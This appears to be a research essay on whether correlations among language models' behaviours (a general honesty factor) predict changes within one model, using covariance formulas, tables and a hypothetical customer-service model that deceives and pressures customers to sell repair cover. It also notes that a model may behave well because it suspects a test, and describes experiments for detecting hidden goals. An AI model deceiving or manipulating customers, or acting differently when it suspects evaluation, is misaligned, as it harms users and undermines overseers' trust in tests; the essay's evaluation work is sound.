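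Some relationships found across language models also hold within one model. For example, a longer answer takes longer to read whether it comes from a wordier model or from the same model writing more than usual, and a company can change the length with an instruction. A general honesty factor might also hold within one model, but the company would have to check. Suppose its model averages 2 out of 10 for both deception and manipulation, while another model averages 6 for deception and 5 for manipulation. In some situations, pressure to sell raises the first model's deception to 6. If the factor holds within that model, its manipulation should rise to about 5 in those situations. If manipulation stays at 2, the difference between the two models is a poor guide to how either of them changes.

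Borsboom and colleagues call a variable *locally homogeneous* if the same factor structure holds between individuals and within every one of them. They suggested temporary states such as mood, arousal and anxiety as candidates. A *locally heterogeneous* variable can have a clear structure between individuals even though the structure within each individual differs. They expected most psychological variables to be locally heterogeneous but acknowledged that nobody knew how common this was. The later studies of people's moods and cognitive performance mostly support their expectation, though the average structure within individuals was sometimes similar to the structure between them.

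Local homogeneity is plausible for language model behaviours that depend on something temporary, such as how hard a customer is pressing. It is much less likely for a behaviour that depends mainly on which developer trained the model, because the developer is the same in every conversation.

### The effect of training

Even if the factor is a genuine cause of both behaviours, the loadings do not settle whether training on one will improve the other, as Petrova and Burden suggest it may. Suppose that training lowers a model's deception by one standard deviation:

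- If the training acts only through the factor, the factor must fall by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so manipulation falls by 0.7 × 1.25 = 0.88.
- If the training acts only on the unique part of deception, for example by teaching the model to quote the manual accurately, manipulation does not change.

The correlation of 0.56 lies between these results because it describes existing differences between models. A model one standard deviation lower on deception is, on average, only 0.8 standard deviations lower on the factor, and so 0.56 lower on manipulation. A particular training method would act through the factor to exactly this extent only by coincidence. Training could even increase manipulation if the model starts pressuring people when it can no longer lie.

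All of this assumes that the factor acts inside the model. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger argued that it must if it is a cause, because a variable that has causal effects in a population must have them in some part of that population, and ultimately in at least one individual. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replies that a position on a factor is only a comparison with others. A score of 1 on general intelligence, for example, means that 84 per cent of people score lower. John's score could fall from 1 to 0 because he became less intelligent, or because everyone else's average rose by one standard deviation while he stayed the same. Smoking is different, because only a change in John can alter whether he smokes.

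A model's score on a general alignment factor is relative in the same way. It would fall if rival developers released better-behaved models, even if the company's model kept treating customers exactly as before.

Borsboom shows in his reply that a factor can be a cause without acting inside an individual, but only if the outcomes are also relative, such as a model's rank on manipulation. He accepts this restriction and says he does not find a purely comparative reading plausible or desirable. The company cares how many of its customers the model manipulates, and making other models better does not change that number. For outcomes like this, Weinberger seems to be right that a causal factor would have to act inside some model. But he assumes that the factor is a cause, which correlations cannot establish, and he concludes only that it acts inside at least one model, which may not be the company's.

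Training experiments are therefore better evidence. Hunter and colleagues came close to testing whether correlations between individuals can predict the side effects of training. They matched their 24 traits to human personality traits and had Claude Opus 5.5 supply the known correlations between those traits in people. They used these correlations to predict how fine-tuning a language model on one trait would change the others. The predictions correlated with the actual side effects at 0.32 overall, and at 0.41 for the pairs of traits most closely related in people.

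So a between-person structure gave some information about training, but a simpler forecast did better. The forecast for each trait was its average change across the other training runs, regardless of which trait the training targeted. This correlated at 0.58 with the actual side effects. In Qwen3.5-9B, these general changes made the model more like the version from before its developer's later training, so almost any kind of fine-tuning may undo some of that training. Two behaviours can therefore change together after fine-tuning even if there is no specific link between them.

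The most direct test of Petrova and Burden's suggestion would be to repeat the forecast using correlations among different developers' models, which Hunter and colleagues did not try. Any such forecast would miss the one-way side effects described earlier. These matter most for fine-tuning, where predicting the effect of trait A on trait B from the effect of B on A gave a correlation of 0.18, compared with 0.56 for reinforcement learning.

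### Goals that factor analysis misses

Suppose the company's model has a goal of selling repair cover, and that deception and manipulation both serve this goal. Whether the two behaviours covary still depends on how often the goal is active.

Let g be 1 in cases where the goal is active and 0 in the others, and let p be the share of cases where it is active. An active goal raises deception by a and manipulation by b:

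x = x₀ + ag

y = y₀ + bg

Here x₀ and y₀ are the scores the model would have without the goal. If they are unrelated to g, the covariance is

cov(x, y) = cov(x₀, y₀) + ab × var(g)

Because g is always 0 or 1, g² equals g, so both have an average of p. The variance of g is the average of g² minus the square of the average of g, which is p − p². The goal therefore adds

p(1 − p)ab

to the covariance. If the goal is active in a fifth of cases and raises deception by 2 points and manipulation by 1.5, it adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.48. If it is active in every case, it adds nothing. The next table also gives the correlation, on the assumption that x₀ and y₀ are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1:

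| Share of cases where the goal is active | Rise in average deception | Covariance added | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 20 per cent | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 50 per cent | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 99 per cent | 1.98 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 100 per cent | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

A goal that is active in 99 per cent of cases raises average deception 99 times as much as one that is active in 1 per cent, but both produce the same small correlation. Factor analysis is therefore worst at detecting the goals that affect a model's behaviour most constantly.

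The cases in this formula can be conversations with one model or models in a sample. A goal can show up in one kind of analysis and be missing from the other:

| The goal | Covariance across models' averages | Covariance within a model |
|---|---|---|
| All models have it, and it is always active | none | none |
| All models have it, and it is active in the same share of conversations | none | yes |
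| Some models have it, and it is always active in them | yes | none |
| Some models have it, and it is active in some of their conversations | yes, but often weak | yes, in those models |

If every developer trained its models to win users' approval, and every model acquired that goal to the same degree, comparing the models would not reveal it. The factors would instead describe the ways the models differ.

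In the last row of the table, the signal across models can be very weak. Suppose one model in five has the sales goal, and the goal is active in a fifth of those models' conversations. Within each of these models, the goal adds 0.48 to the covariance. Averaging over all of a model's conversations reduces the shifts from 2 and 1.5 points to 0.4 and 0.3. The goal therefore adds only 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.02 to the covariance across the models' averages.

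The formula also assumes that the goal increases both behaviours at once. A model that needs only one way to make a sale might lie in half of the cases where the goal is active and apply pressure in the other half. With p = 0.2, the goal would then add −0.03 to the covariance instead of 0.48. If the goal were always active, it would add −0.75. An analyst who found this negative covariance might well conclude that deception and manipulation come from opposing dispositions, when both serve the same goal. The assumption is a serious limitation because goal-directed behaviour typically involves choosing different means in different circumstances.

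A goal that is always active affects only the averages, and factor analysis can't identify what causes an average. The company could instead run an experiment, removing the sales target from the system prompt to see whether average deception falls.

### Factors that are not goals

A factor can also appear within a model that has no relevant goal. Suppose the company's model becomes more careful when a conversation seems risky, for instance because a customer mentions a gas leak or a lawyer. In the fifth of conversations where this happens, its deception score falls by 2 points and its manipulation score by 1.5. Because the two scores fall together, perceived risk adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.48 to their covariance, as much as the sales goal did. As described earlier, the topic of a conversation can have the same effect.

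Two separate goals can also produce a single factor. The model might deceive customers to avoid complaints and manipulate them to sell repair cover. If both goals become active when a customer reports a fault, the covariance is again 0.48. An analyst would find one factor and could easily attribute it to one goal.

A position on a factor is just as ambiguous. Borsboom and colleagues describe two equally intelligent people who both fail a test item, one because he can't remember a series of patterns and the other because he can't picture a shape after it turns. Similarly, two language models may have the same low score for deception because one checks the manual before answering and the other avoids talking about faults. They would give very different answers to a customer who needs to know whether a heater is dangerous.

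### How to test for a goal

To attribute a goal to its model, the company has to change what the goal requires while keeping the rest of the situation as similar as possible. Suppose the heater has a known fault. In some conversations, the customer will cancel the whole purchase on learning of the fault, so the truth would cost the model a sale of repair cover. In others, the customer has already bought the heater, and hearing about the fault would make the cover more attractive. The conversations are equally risky and concern the same product. Three explanations of the model's behaviour then predict different average deception scores (the numbers are invented):

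| Explanation | The truth would lose the sale | The truth would help the sale |
|---|---|---|
| A goal of selling repair cover | 4 | 1 |
| A general readiness to deceive | 4 | 4 |
| Caution in risky conversations | 2 | 2 |

A score of 4 followed by a score of 1 would be evidence that the model has a sales goal, but a habit of not mentioning faults before a purchase would produce the same scores. The company could distinguish the two by having its website display the fault notice automatically, so that the model can no longer hide the fault. A model with a sales goal should then try another way to make the sale, such as claiming that the offer ends today, while a model with only the habit would have no such reason to.

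The company would then have to repeat the test with other products, because a goal is a lasting disposition. It should also run the test without the sales target in the system prompt. If the pattern disappears without the target, the goal belongs to the deployed variant and not to the weights alone.

Petrova and Burden's scenarios provide some evidence of this kind, because behaving well in them puts the model at a disadvantage, such as having to admit an embarrassing error or give up an objective. A model's responses to them are therefore more direct evidence of its goals than its position on the general factor is. However, a model might behave well in these scenarios out of honesty or because it suspects a test. Matched pairs of scenarios, with honesty a disadvantage in one and useful in the other, would be more informative.

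### The case for transfer

One good reason to expect some agreement between findings across many models and what happens in one is that developers use similar training methods and much of the same text, so training may create the same links between behaviours in every model. Hunter and colleagues' experiments give this some support. When they used the same method and data on different base models, the side effects correlated between models at 0.83 for system prompts, 0.71 for fine-tuning, 0.63 for reinforcement learning and 0.54 for examples in the prompt. A developer could therefore use a training experiment on one model to make a reasonable forecast for another, although the three base models came from only two families.

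However, this kind of transfer doesn't depend on a factor found across models. If every model received the same training, and it had the same effect on each, the models' averages would not differ. Comparing the models would then reveal no factor, even if deception and manipulation were closely linked within each one.

The second reason is that a theory of how individual models work can predict patterns both within one model and across many. *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* illustrates this with a computer model of panic disorder, in which bodily arousal makes a person feel threatened and the feeling of threat increases arousal. This loop can end in a panic attack. Borsboom and Haslbeck simulated 500 people for four weeks. From this one theory they derived both how arousal and threat affect each other from minute to minute in one person and how symptoms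 correlate across the 500.

Theorists had already used data about differences between people to correct an earlier version of that theory, which predicted that anyone who had panic attacks would also develop persistent worry and avoidance. A large survey found people who had occasional attacks without these other symptoms, so the new version included a person's belief that they could cope without escaping.

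The method works less well in the opposite direction. Borsboom and Haslbeck point out that a theory about differences between people usually does not specify the process inside each person. For example, genes could cause differences in intelligence by affecting brain size, how readily connections in the brain change, or many small processes at once. Similarly, a theory that some developers' models are more honest than others' is compatible with many accounts of what happens in a conversation.

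A simple theory of the sales goal shows what formal reasoning can add. Let Gᵢ be the strength of the goal in model i, and let sₜ be 1 in conversations where misleading or pressuring the customer would help to make a sale and 0 in the rest. The theory is that

deception = 2 × Gᵢ × sₜ + random variation

manipulation = 1.5 × Gᵢ × sₜ + random variation

where the random variation in the two behaviours is unrelated. It follows that models with higher average deception should also have higher average manipulation, so the theory predicts a factor across models. If a comparison of many models found no such relation, although the models differed in average deception, this would count against the theory. But finding one would not confirm it, because developers who trained against both behaviours separately could produce the same averages.

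The theory also predicts that, within model i, the covariance between the two behaviours is 3 × Gᵢ² × the variance of sₜ. If the stakes are present in half of the conversations, that variance is 0.25. A model with a goal strength of 1 should then have an average deception score 1 point higher than it would without the goal, and a covariance of 0.75. With a goal strength of 0.5, the average should be only 0.5 points higher and the covariance 0.19. Halving the effect on the average should therefore reduce the covariance to a quarter, and both the effect and the covariance should disappear in conversations where nothing is at stake.
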